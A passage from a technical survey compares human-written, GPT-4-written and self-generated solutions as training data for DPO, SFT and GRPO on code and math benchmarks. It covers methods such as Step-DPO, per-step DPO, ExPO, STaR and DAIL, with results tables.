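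These percentages understate the role of SFT. As the loss is written, the SFT term sums over tokens and raises the chosen program's log-likelihood with weight $1-\alpha$, while the DPO term's weight starts at $0.05\alpha$ when $\beta=0.1$. For the self-sample, the weights are 0.30 for SFT and 0.035 for DPO, and they are equal only when $\alpha$ reaches about 0.95. APO would therefore treat an improbable human program almost purely as an SFT example, which avoids the collapse but loses most of the training signal from the rejected program.

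### DPO on the model's own CodeContests programs

PPO did better than DPO in every comparison above, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss function, because PPO also trains on newly generated programs throughout, while DPO uses a fixed dataset. A fairer test of DPO uses different programs for the same problems.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues ran such a test when they applied their method to CodeContests. They drew extra samples to get enough correct programs, then trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, Magicoder-S-DS and Magicoder-DS. Average accuracy on HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions barely changed with DPO, going from 71.9% to 72.0% for Magicoder-S-DS and from 66.1% to 66.0% for Magicoder-DS. The KTO and DPO scores for Magicoder-DS are identical on all four benchmarks, which may be a copying error, but accuracy also barely changed for Magicoder-S-DS.

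So neither the CodeContests problems nor the DPO loss is enough on its own to ruin a model. The comparison with Xu and colleagues is loose, though, because *PLUM* used a lower learning rate ($5\times10^{-7}$), updated only a small set of added parameters and tested on much easier problems. The collapse most plausibly came from a combination of chosen and rejected programs that both came from outside the model, training strong enough to make both much less likely, and the lack of a loss term to keep the chosen program's probability up. It is unknown how much of the collapse was due to people having written the chosen programs.

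### Where later work gets its chosen programs

Most later methods sample the chosen code from a model, which avoids the question. *PLUM* drops any task for which the policy generates no passing program, and it never trains on the solutions that come with its datasets. Many of those solutions were not written by humans, since GPT-3.5 generated OSS-Instruct, one of the three datasets.

Human-written code is often used only to check answers. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studies turning questions into database queries. The chosen answer is a sampled solution with written reasoning, and it counts as correct if its query returns the same result as the gold query. The gold query itself is never the chosen answer. In *KwaiSQL* (2026), the model sees two sampled queries and the chosen response is only the label of the better one, so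 the preference loss never acts on the text of a query.

Other papers build preference pairs around qualities that correctness tests don't measure. *Mellum* (2025), on a code-completion model, samples both completions in each pair from the model after SFT and uses another language model to judge which is more readable and useful. *SkelDPO* (2026) pairs fast correct programs with slow correct ones. A gold solution isn't necessarily the better choice when speed is the goal, since a correct reference program can be slow.

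*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does use dataset solutions, but only after a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model has rewritten each one as several small functions. The rewrites have to pass the original tests, and 5,018 did. The model being trained then receives each program's outline, with the function bodies removed, and fills in the missing code eight times. The model writes the text of these samples, but their structure comes from the reference solution, so they fall somewhere between human and self-written code.

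For two smaller Qwen models, the rewritten solutions were added as positive examples and made up about 44% of the training data. Nechnech and colleagues left them out for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, saying that off-policy programs lowered performance. The experiment they cite replaced DeepSeek-Coder's own samples with samples from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and did not test the rewritten solutions. With KTO, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, was 11.2%, down from 12.7% without any change. On the hard part of BigCodeBench it fell from 12.2% to 11.5%, a difference of one problem out of 148, while on HumanEval it rose by about one point.

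### Own programs against those of other models

None of these papers compares human-written with self-sampled chosen programs on the same problems while keeping the rejected programs fixed. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues, who trained four models with KTO on their own samples and on samples from other models. The table gives average accuracy on HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions.

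| Model being trained | Before | Own samples | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's | Codestral-22B's | DeepSeek-Coder-33B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 76.8% | 79.3% | 78.4% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1% | 70.9% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 67.0% |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9% | 76.0% | 75.8% | 74.1% | 73.8% |

Training on a model's own samples gave the best result in every row, though sometimes by only 0.2 points. Training on another model's programs still beat no training. For three of the four models, programs from the 33-billion-parameter model helped less than programs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model is more capable. Changing the source changed both the passing and the failing programs, so the table can't show which of the two mattered.

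A rougher comparison, between *CodeDPO*'s results and those published for *PLUM*, points the other way. On HumanEval, training on DeepSeekCoder-v2's programs scored 0.6 to 3 points higher than *PLUM*'s training on self-samples for four of the five models that both papers used, and four points lower for the fifth. But *CodeDPO* had 114,000 pairs, while *PLUM* drew on at most 1,500 tasks per dataset. A large supply of another model's code may make up for being off-policy, at least when the loss includes an SFT term.

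## Solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini against the model's own correct samples

Code models improved most when they trained on their own programs, but those experiments changed the passing and failing programs at the same time. Two 2024 papers on mathematics come closer to changing only who wrote the correct solution. In both, a stronger model wrote the outside solutions, so the results apply to human solutions only by analogy.

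GPT-4's solutions are probably less mismatched than human-written ones. Ren and colleagues measured the perplexity of GPT-4's solutions under Mistral-7B, and it corresponds to an average log-probability of about −0.74 per token. This is between the averages Yan and colleagues found for self-samples and human solutions, though they used a different model.

### Correcting a single step

Lai and colleagues designed Step-DPO to correct a solution at the point where it goes wrong. They build each pair in three stages:

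1. *Error collection.* The model solves problems with known answers in numbered steps, and a program keeps the solutions whose final answer is wrong.
2. *Localization.* A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected text.
3. *Rectification.* The model continues several times from the last correct step. The first new step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen text. A person or GPT-4 can then remove chosen steps that are themselves wrong.

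One of their problems is to find the smallest positive $x$ for which $x+4609$ leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. The model correctly reduced this to finding the remainder of −2505. In its fourth step it added $12\times210$ and got 30 instead of 15, which led to the answer 6. A new continuation from the third step divided −2505 by 12, got a remainder of −9 and added 12 to reach the correct answer, 3. The preference pair contrasts only these two versions of the fourth step.

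The loss is the DPO loss with the correct steps before the error added to the prompt. Training therefore does not lower the probability of those steps, which it would do if the whole solution were the rejected answer. A later method, *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), scores every step with a separate reward model instead of correcting only the first wrong one.

Lai and colleagues tested whether the source of a correction matters by comparing GPT-4's rewrites of the wrong steps with corrections from the model itself, Qwen2-7B after SFT.

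| Training | MATH |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 54.8% |
| DPO on whole solutions | 55.0% |
| Step-DPO with GPT-4's corrected steps | 55.1% |
| Step-DPO with the model's own corrected steps | 55.8% |

They conclude in their abstract that self-generated data works better than data from humans or GPT-4. But GPT-4 wrote all the outside corrections here, so the comparison did not test human-written steps.

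The 0.7-point gap, or 35 of the 5,000 test problems, could also be due to chance. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so if the scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.0 points. The comparison is more precise than that because both models answered the same problems, but how much more precise depends on how often only one model was right. The gap would reach two standard errors only if that happened on at most about 6% of the problems. These estimates leave out variation between training runs.

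Using Qwen2-7B made a difference between solution sources harder to detect, because Step-DPO raised its MATH score by one point, the smallest gain among the eight models that Lai and colleagues trained. The 72-billion-parameter version gained three points after the same kind of SFT, so a difference would have been easier to detect on that model.

The two sets of corrections may differ in difficulty as well as authorship, because GPT-4 can still supply a correction when none of the model's own continuations reaches the right answer.

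Qwen's "own" steps probably resembled DeepSeekMath's writing, because the model had gone through SFT on 299,000 DeepSeekMath solutions before preference training.

### Self-samples worth twice the data

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, used whole solutions and far more data. They had GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro generate problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH and write one solution to each. GPT-4 produced about five times as many as Gemini. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B in two ways, using between 8,000 and 128,000 problems.

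The first procedure was SFT on the stronger models' solutions. In the second, called rejection fine-tuning, they sampled 100 solutions per problem from a model trained with this SFT and kept up to four varied ones whose final answer matched the stronger model's. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these samples.

Rejection fine-tuning produced a better model than SFT at every dataset size. It did about as well as SFT trained on twice as many problems, although its solutions came from a 7-billion-parameter model. Neither procedure used rejected answers, so the result shows which solutions are better to imitate, rather than which work better in a preference pair.

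Doubling the number of problems reduces the error rate under SFT only modestly. The error rate fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. The table applies these exponents to illustrative starting error rates.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting error rate | 24.0% | 57.0% |
| With twice the data | 21.6% | 55.1% |
| With eight times the data | 17.6% | 51.4% |

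A doubling is therefore worth about two points on either benchmark.

Part of the advantage of the model's own samples could come from having up to four solutions per problem instead of one. When Setlur and colleagues kept only one self-sample per problem, training on these samples still beat training on the stronger models' solutions by more than one point on both benchmarks. That gap is at least half the gain from doubling the data on MATH, but it is also close to the sampling error, since a single GSM8K score near 80% has a standard error of 1.1 points.

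The GPT-4 and Gemini solutions may also have contained more errors than the model's own correct samples. Setlur and colleagues assumed that the stronger models' answers were correct and removed only duplicates, badly formatted solutions and obvious failures. But Lai and colleagues reported that GPT-4-Turbo solved only 73% of MATH's test problems. If it was no more reliable on the problems it invented, about a quarter of its MATH-style solutions were wrong.

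A self-sample entered the training set only if its answer matched the reference answer, and two models are less likely to agree on a wrong answer than on a right one. If any problems dropped out because no sample matched, many of them would therefore have had wrong reference answers, and this filtering would have given the self-samples an advantage. Setlur and colleagues describe the one-solution sets as covering the same problems, which would rule out the advantage if the match is exact. Human gold solutions would rarely have such errors, so the twofold result may overstate how much self-samples would outperform them.

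### The likelihood explanation

Setlur and colleagues attribute the advantage of the model's own correct samples to their higher probability under the original model, which they showed with a histogram of negative log-likelihoods for both kinds of solution. They argue that a model tends to memorize solutions that are hard to fit, which helps less on new problems than learning a general method.

The histogram runs from 0 to 1.4. If these are per-token values, as their size suggests, Yan and colleagues' average of 1.43 for human MATH solutions would fall just beyond its right edge. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that, if the explanation is right, human solutions would be at a greater disadvantage than GPT-4's.

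The evidence for this explanation is correlational, though. The self-samples could also have differed in length, layout or the number of written steps. They came from a model that had already learned from GPT-4's and Gemini's solutions, so they may have combined the stronger models' methods with wording that suited the smaller model.

### Right answers through wrong steps

An answer check can pass a solution with faulty reasoning. In one GSM8K-style problem, a pizza recipe needs 10 cups of water, 16 cups of flour and half as many teaspoons of salt as cups of flour. The problem asks for the combined number of cups and teaspoons, which is $10+16+8=34$. One of the model's solutions that was marked correct converts teaspoons to cups at the wrong rate, calculates $128/16=8$ cups of salt and arrives at 34. It then puts the salt at 21.33 cups and still gives 34 as the answer.

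Such cases weaken Hwang and colleagues' argument that a correct number is hard to reach by luck. The model can reach it without guessing at random if it makes an irrelevant calculation and then returns to the right calculation.

When Setlur and colleagues kept adding self-samples for the same 8,000 or 16,000 problems, accuracy levelled off on MATH and eventually fell on GSM8K. They attribute this to wrong or irrelevant steps in samples that passed the answer check. SFT raises the probability of every step in a training solution, so the model can learn to associate a bad step with the correct one that follows it. On a new problem, the same bad step may lead to a wrong answer.

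Repetition of the same problems is another possible cause. The error rate kept falling as more solutions from the stronger models were added, but each of those solutions was for a new problem. No run added many GPT-4 solutions for a fixed set of problems, so the results don't separate the effect of repetition from that of wrong steps.

Two further experiments support their explanation. In one, they inserted misleading steps, which usually led the model to a wrong answer, at random points in correct self-samples. Every solution still ended with the right answer, but a model trained on them did worse than the one trained on GPT-4's and Gemini's solutions. A randomly inserted step disrupts a solution more than a natural mistake does, so the result shows that bad steps can do harm, but not how much they did in the original data.

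In the other experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained only on steps that made a right answer more likely, and adding more self-samples no longer caused the problem. Poor reasoning in a verified self-sample can therefore cancel the benefit of its higher probability under the model, especially when many samples come from the same problem. A carefully written human solution is less likely to contain poor reasoning steps.

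### Finding the step to reject

The same paper's preference experiments use per-step DPO, which estimates the value of each step in an incorrect solution. Let $Q_i$ be the probability that a continuation from the first $i$ steps reaches the right answer. The advantage of step $i$ is $A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}$. If the chance of success is 60% before a step and 10% after it, the step's advantage is −0.5.

Setlur and colleagues count a continuation as successful if any of five attempts succeeds. A 50% chance per attempt then becomes 97%, a 10% chance becomes 41%, and a 1% chance becomes 5%. This criterion identifies steps from which the model can hardly recover and largely misses those that only make success somewhat less likely.

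Per-step DPO performed as well as SFT trained on eight times as many problems. By the same scaling estimate, that is a gain of between five and six points on MATH. Standard DPO on whole solutions did not beat SFT, and tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent it from getting worse as the data grew. Pairing each correct solution with the least similar incorrect one helped somewhat, as would be expected if similarity within a pair causes likelihood displacement.

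The eightfold saving applies only to the number of problems and outside solutions. The method also needs many continuations from every step of several incorrect solutions per problem. Setlur and colleagues spent about $3,000 on OpenAI credits to generate the data, and repeating all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on clusters of eight H100 processors. The saving would matter more for expert solutions, which cost far more than generated ones.

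Per-step DPO follows a procedure by Hwang and colleagues, who tested different ways of forming the pairs. In their version, the model writes four continuations from each step of an incorrect solution. The first step whose continuations all fail becomes the rejected text, and a correct continuation from just before that step becomes the chosen text. The model being trained, DeepSeek-Math-7B, wrote all the solutions in this comparison.

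| Chosen text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole incorrect solution | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| Correct continuation | First wrong step | 78.5% | 37.7% |
| First step of the correct continuation | First wrong step | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Correct continuation | First wrong step and everything after it | 75.9% | 36.8% |

Changing the form of the preference pair moved the MATH score by up to 2.8 points, four times the gap that Lai and colleagues found between sources of solutions. The third row, which is close to Step-DPO's design, scored lower here than choosing the entire continuation.

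Gold solutions don't fit this kind of pair easily. The chosen text has to continue from the model's own correct steps, whereas a dataset's solution starts from the beginning and may solve the problem differently. A person would have to write a new correction for each mistake, as GPT-4 did in Lai and colleagues' work.

### Who wrote the chosen solutions

The eightfold result could be evidence in favour of outside solutions, because the published algorithm uses them as chosen answers. For each problem, it pairs the GPT-4 or Gemini solution and each verified self-sample with the model's incorrect attempts, which are cut off after the worst step. The reference model was already trained with SFT on the outside solutions. Each problem has at most four self-samples, so the outside solution would supply at least a fifth of the chosen answers if all were used equally.

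In their implementation details, however, Setlur and colleagues state that they generated both the chosen and the rejected answers from the rejection fine-tuning data, which consists of the model's own samples. The stronger models may therefore have supplied many of the chosen answers or none.

If the published algorithm is accurate, DPO can work well with many chosen answers from outside the model, provided the model has first learned them through SFT. This would fit Rafailov and colleagues' advice and Xu and colleagues' safety results. If the implementation details are accurate instead, the eightfold gain came from preference training on the model's own samples, and the outside solutions contributed only through the earlier SFT.

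Under either description, prior SFT alone was not enough, because standard DPO started from the same kind of model and failed to improve on it. The experiments also don't show that prior SFT was necessary, since every per-step DPO run included it.

The theory behind the method does suggest a reason to run SFT first. Setlur and colleagues prove that if the two answers share their earlier steps and the pairs follow a suitable distribution, the best policy under DPO chooses each step $s_i$ according to

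$$\pi(s_i\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(s_i\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\exp(A_i/\beta).$$

An advantage cannot exceed 1, so with $\beta=0.1$, their setting for MATH, even a decisive step gains at most 10 nats over a step with zero advantage. Based on the averages from Yan and colleagues, a 30-token step would have a log-likelihood of about −43 in a human author's wording and −11 in the model's own. This reweighting cannot close the 32-nat gap, so the human wording would stay improbable unless SFT had raised its probability first.

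### Too much SFT beforehand

Setlur and colleagues showed that SFT can also go on for too long, using GPT-2, a small older model, on an artificial task. Each problem describes a graph in which two paths leave a central node, and the model has to write out the path to a given end node. The first node after the centre is hard to choose because the model has to trace the path back from the end. A model that picks a path at random is right half the time.

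They ran SFT on 30,000 graphs and started per-step DPO from different points in that training. When per-step DPO started after 60 or 200 updates, it quickly reduced the error on new graphs, while further SFT barely did. When it started after 580 updates, it did no better than SFT alone. By then the model had memorized the difficult node in the training graphs, so its continuations already succeeded and the step values no longer showed where it needed to improve. In the mathematics experiments, they ran only two epochs of SFT before sampling solutions, compared with up to five for the SFT models they evaluated.

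By their own account, a model is most likely to memorize the solutions it finds least probable. Enough SFT to make the wording of human gold solutions familiar might therefore also be enough for the model to memorize them. Measuring accuracy on held-out problems would help show when to stop training.

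## Human worked solutions against explanations the model writes from the answer

GPT-4's and Gemini's solutions were only stand-ins for human ones. Yan and colleagues compared human solutions with the model's own samples as the chosen response in DPO and found almost no difference on MATH. Zhou and colleagues compared human solutions with explanations the model wrote when given the answer, and found much larger differences, mostly in favour of the explanations. Their method, ExPO, is meant for problems the model cannot yet solve and so has no correct samples for.

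### Explaining a known answer

To build each preference pair, ExPO first gives the model only the problem, and the solution it writes becomes the rejected response. ExPO then gives the model the problem and the correct final answer, and the model's explanation of how to reach that answer becomes the chosen response. During training the prompt contains only the problem, so the model has to learn to write the explanation without being given the answer.

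In one example, a box holds six cards. Three are black on both sides, two are red on both sides, and one has a side of each colour. Someone draws a card and sees a red side, and the problem asks for the probability that the other side is also red. Four of the five red sides belong to the all-red cards, so the answer is 4/5. Without the answer, the model counts five red sides but attributes all five to the all-red cards, which gives a probability of 1. When given the answer, it attributes four of the five to them and gets 4/5.

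The explanation also gives the total number of sides as six, although six cards have twelve. This mistake doesn't affect the result, so checking only the final answer would miss it. Zhou and colleagues did not check the explanations step by step, and their annotated version of the example marks the faulty step as correct. They did have GPT-4o compare explanations with ordinary solutions by the number of correct steps, and it strongly favoured the explanations.

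They also prove that an explanation is, on average, at least as likely as ordinary reasoning to lead to the right answer. Let $X$ be the probability that a given piece of reasoning ends in the right answer. The average of $X$ is $\mathbb{E}[X]$ for ordinary reasoning and $\mathbb{E}[X^2]/\mathbb{E}[X]$ for explanations, which is never smaller. Suppose a tenth of the model's ordinary reasoning succeeds with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.05. Ordinary reasoning then succeeds 13.5% of the time, and explanations 62%.

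The proof assumes that a model given the answer writes each line of reasoning with the probability Bayes' rule assigns to it. Explanations then follow exactly the same distribution as ordinary samples that reached the right answer. An explanation would therefore serve as a verified self-sample, and at a success rate of 1% it would take one attempt instead of about 100. A real model given the answer may not behave this way, because it can also write faulty steps and attach the answer at the end.

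### Results with DPO

Zhou and colleagues trained two small chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the offline version, the initial model writes all the explanations and rejected answers before training starts. In the online version, the current model periodically writes new ones. Human solutions stay fixed, so in pairs that use them, only the rejected answers are updated online. The table gives pass@4 (success within four attempts).

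| Model and test | Offline, explanations | Offline, human solutions | Online, explanations | Online, human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 45.7% | 38.7% | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 71.2% | 63.7% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen, MATH | 54.3% | 43.7% | 60.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 80.1% | 69.6% | 85.4% | 76.3% |

In the offline setting, explanations led to higher scores than human solutions in all four comparisons, by 7 to 11 points. In the online setting they did so in three, but Llama scored 3.4 points higher on MATH with human solutions. This is an exception to the table caption's claim that explanations "consistently outperformed" human solutions in both settings. The standard error of a difference between two such scores on MATH's 5,000 test problems is about one point, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain the exception, though variation between training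 runs could.

The exception may be due to the content of the solutions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that human solutions point more strongly toward the right answer, while explanations are more probable under the model. MATH is the harder benchmark and Llama was usually the weaker model, so its explanations there may have been poor enough that the human solutions' better content mattered more than the explanations' higher probability. This is only a guess, because the offline result for the same model and benchmark went the other way.

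Switching to online training raised scores by an average of 9.5 points with human solutions and 6.6 points with explanations. The human solutions did not change, so fresh rejected answers probably account for much of the 9.5-point gain.

The DPO loss may explain why. With a fixed set of rejected answers, training can widen the margin by making old mistakes less and less probable. Fresh samples come from the current model, so their average log-probability gain over the reference model is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Right after a refresh, the loss can therefore be low only if the chosen answer has gained even more. This argument averages over all samples, not just incorrect ones, but it fits Zhou and colleagues' report that the misleadingly low loss disappeared in online training.

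Training curves for Llama on MATH illustrate the low-loss problem. With human solutions as the chosen responses, the loss dropped quickly but pass@4 hardly improved. The loss fell more gradually with the model's own explanations, and accuracy ended up much higher.

Consistent with this account, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave the explanations a significantly higher log-likelihood than the human solutions on the test problems of both datasets. In one problem, which is to compute $9!/8!$, the human solution writes out both products and cancels them in a single line, while the explanation defines the factorial, points out that $9!=9\times8!$ and then divides. The explanation is therefore more complete as well as more probable, and the experiments don't separate these two advantages.

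### How fair the DPO comparison is

Training on the human solutions used none of the usual protections against distribution mismatch. It started from the released chat models, without the preliminary SFT that Rafailov and colleagues advise for off-policy pairs, and the loss had no NLL term. The offline results therefore show how human solutions perform in plain DPO, and adding these protections might narrow the gap.

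The rejected answers may also have put human solutions at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues sample them from the problem alone and don't mention checking that they are wrong. The trained models solved between 64% and 85% of GSM8K within four attempts, so some of the rejected answers there were probably correct. Pairing a human solution with a correct sample teaches the model only to recognize the author, as in SPIN. When the chosen response is an explanation, the model writes both answers, so their styles differ less. They still differ somewhat. For example, the explanation of the card problem ends with a paragraph that justifies the answer a second time.

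The experiments also lack a run with the model's own verified samples as the chosen answers. They show that explanations usually beat human solutions, but they don't test whether explanations beat those samples on problems where the model can produce them.

### Problems of different difficulty

Zhou and colleagues also tested ExPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to each problem, scores them with an answer check and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. As with other methods that compare samples, training stalls when every answer in the group is wrong.

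ExPO fills this gap by adding a term to the GRPO objective:

$$0.04\,\log\pi_\theta(\text{explanation and answer}\mid\text{problem}).$$

The term amounts to SFT on explanations that the initial model wrote. A comparison run used SFT on human solutions instead. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at each of MATH's five difficulty levels, after training on the full MATH training set.

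| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with explanations, 4 attempts | 96% | 91% | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| GRPO with SFT on human solutions, 4 attempts | 95% | 89% | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO alone, 4 attempts | 91% | 84% | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| Untrained model, 64 attempts | 97% | 88% | 75% | 32% | 4% |
| Untrained model, 128 attempts | 97% | 93% | 80% | 42% | 9% |

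The source of the solutions made little difference on easy problems. On level 5, the model solved about 305 of the 1,324 test problems with its own explanations, 159 with human solutions and 26 with neither. Human solutions provided about half of the improvement that explanations did on level 5, and about 70% on level 4.

The model trained with human solutions also solved more level-5 problems in four attempts than the untrained model did in 128. GRPO alone did not achieve this, which suggests that outside solutions can do more than increase how often the model gives correct answers it could already produce.

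The untrained model's scores, however, are suspiciously low. Weighted by the number of problems at each level, they amount to solving only about half of the test set with 64 attempts at each problem. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same family, solved 88% of a sample of these problems with eight attempts at each. The evaluation used a minimal prompt and an automatic answer matcher, so some failures may have been due to the format of the answer. If so, part of the gain from either kind of solution could be better formatting.

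Results for other model sizes, on the whole MATH test set, point in the same direction:

| Model | GRPO alone | With SFT on human solutions | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3% | 35.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.5% | 38.8% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.4% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.3% | 61.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | 79.8% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

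Human solutions added 4 to 12 points for the four smaller models. For the two larger ones they added less than 2, while explanations still added at least 5. Better models leave fewer problems unsolved, so human solutions have less room to help. But for the largest models Zhou and colleagues also switched to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and may have limited how much the models could learn from unfamiliar text. None of the models is large by current standards, and the DPO experiments covered only the two with 3 billion parameters.

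In tests with explanations, Zhou and colleagues tried several weights for the added term and chose 0.04. A weight of 0.5 lowered accuracy, and 0.01 slowed learning. The best weight for human solutions may be different.

In a synthetic experiment in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), guidance also helped most where the model's own samples failed. GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems but stayed at 0% on hard ones. The paper's method, which gives the model hints during training, reached 99.5% on the hard problems. It needed only 7.4 successful guided answers per run on average, because the same difficult decisions came up in many problems.

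In the same experiment, when the full rationale, including the final answer, stayed in the prompt during training, the model learned to exploit it. Its accuracy fell to the 1% expected by chance once the rationale was removed. ExPO avoids this failure by removing the answer from the prompt before training on the explanation.

### STaR and the risk of empty explanations

The idea of showing a model the answer to a problem it failed goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), though Zhou and colleagues say they arrived at it independently. In each round, the model attempts every problem, and where it fails, it sees the correct answer and tries again. Zelikman and colleagues call this second attempt rationalization. STaR then trains the original model with SFT on every solution that ended in the right answer, with the hint removed, and uses no rejected answers.

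For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, rationalization raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, or about eight test problems. Rationalization contributed solutions for just 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems, because GPT-J rarely wrote a solution that ended in the right answer even when given that answer.

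A model therefore needs some ability before it can usefully explain an answer. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that if a model can't improve its reasoning when given the answer, reinforcement learning is unlikely to help it much on that problem. They consider SFT better suited to teaching new knowledge. Human solutions to such problems may still be useful, but as SFT data rather than as chosen responses in preference pairs.

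Zelikman and colleagues also tried replacing rationalization with more varied samples, drawn at a higher temperature. The resulting models were consistently worse than models trained with neither rationalization nor higher-temperature samples. At the higher temperature, more samples reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and training on them hurt performance on new problems.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), by contrast, found in preliminary tests for *Beyond Human Data* that rationalization substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning. They dropped it and used ordinary samples from Google's PaLM 2 models that passed an answer check or test cases. SFT on these samples beat SFT on human solutions on both MATH and APPS.

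Differences between the starting models may explain the disagreement. GPT-J solved 3% of GSM8K before training, so a correct answer sampled at a high temperature was often luck. PaLM 2 was far more capable and could produce many sound solutions without being shown the answer. Neither paper compared human solutions with model-written explanations in preference pairs.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) warns that a model given the answer first can write misleading explanations that "merely justify precommitted answers". DPO can reinforce such reasoning, just as SFT can reinforce faulty steps in the model's own verified samples.

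### Explanations against ordinary correct samples

The closest later evidence on the comparison missing from ExPO comes from SFT. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two sets of 800 correct responses. The model, which writes long reasoning before its answer, wrote one set normally and the other after seeing a full correct solution with its reasoning. The table gives accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

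| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SFT on ordinary correct responses | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| SFT on correct responses written with a solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Training on the ordinary responses changed accuracy little, while training on the guided ones reduced it severely, even though they were correct and the model had written them itself. Guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for ordinary ones, and contained few expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "maybe". Kim, Luo and colleagues argue that the model needs these expressions to notice and correct its mistakes. When they penalized such words during GRPO, accuracy also fell, though by less than when they trained the model to match a copy of itself that could see the solution.

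ExPO reveals only the final answer, which probably distorts the response less. In a separate test on 100 problems, Kim, Luo and colleagues varied how much of the solution the model could see:

| What the model sees besides the problem | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Expressions of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 183 |
| The solution's final write-up, without the reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 160 |
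| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 9 |

The write-up raised accuracy by 48 points and left the style of the responses almost unchanged. A bare answer contains even less information than the write-up, so explanations written from the answer alone should stay closer to the model's ordinary samples. The models in ExPO's experiments also write short solutions, so they have less of this behaviour to lose.

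The results for long-reasoning models are still a reason for caution, because a response can be on-policy in its wording but lack the search the model needs when it has no hint. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) found a similar effect during reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for agreeing with a copy of itself that had extra information shortened its responses and reduced exploration, without improving accuracy. Rewarding disagreement with that copy briefly raised accuracy, but the model then began to write long responses with little reasoning.

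## Rewriting human solutions in the model's own words

A model given only the final answer still has to work out the argument, and on hard problems it often can't. A human solution supplies the argument, but in a form meant for human readers. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore give the model the human solution, have it write its own version, and train on that version.

### What expert solutions leave out

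Mendes and colleagues call the steps that experts skip "didactic shortcuts". An expert writes "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and leaves the algebra to the reader. In one geometry problem, the expert's solution doesn't show why angle AOM is acute, though a practised reader can work it out. The model's own version includes the reason.

A model works through a problem as it writes, so if it leaves out a step, it hasn't done that step. SFT on the expert's text makes the model more likely to state a conclusion directly after its premises. On a new problem, the model may then state a false conclusion that it has not derived.

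Expert solutions also leave out the failed attempts, so a model can't learn from them how to recognise a dead end and turn back.

### How DAIL rewrites a solution

Mendes and colleagues propose Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), which uses two copies of one model. The "student" receives only the problem, while the "teacher", a frozen copy, also receives the human solution.

For ordinary chat models, the teacher can write the new solution alone. It is prompted to reason as if solving the problem for the first time, to derive every intermediate result, and never to mention the reference solution. For the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rewritten solutions were about four times as long as the human ones.

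Reasoning models often mention the reference solution anyway, and they correct themselves less when they can see it. For these models, the student and the teacher write together, one token at a time:

1. The student proposes a token without seeing the solution.
2. If the teacher gives that token a probability of at least 0.8, the token stays.
3. Otherwise the teacher samples a token instead.

Writing stops after 256 tokens, because a complete reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands.

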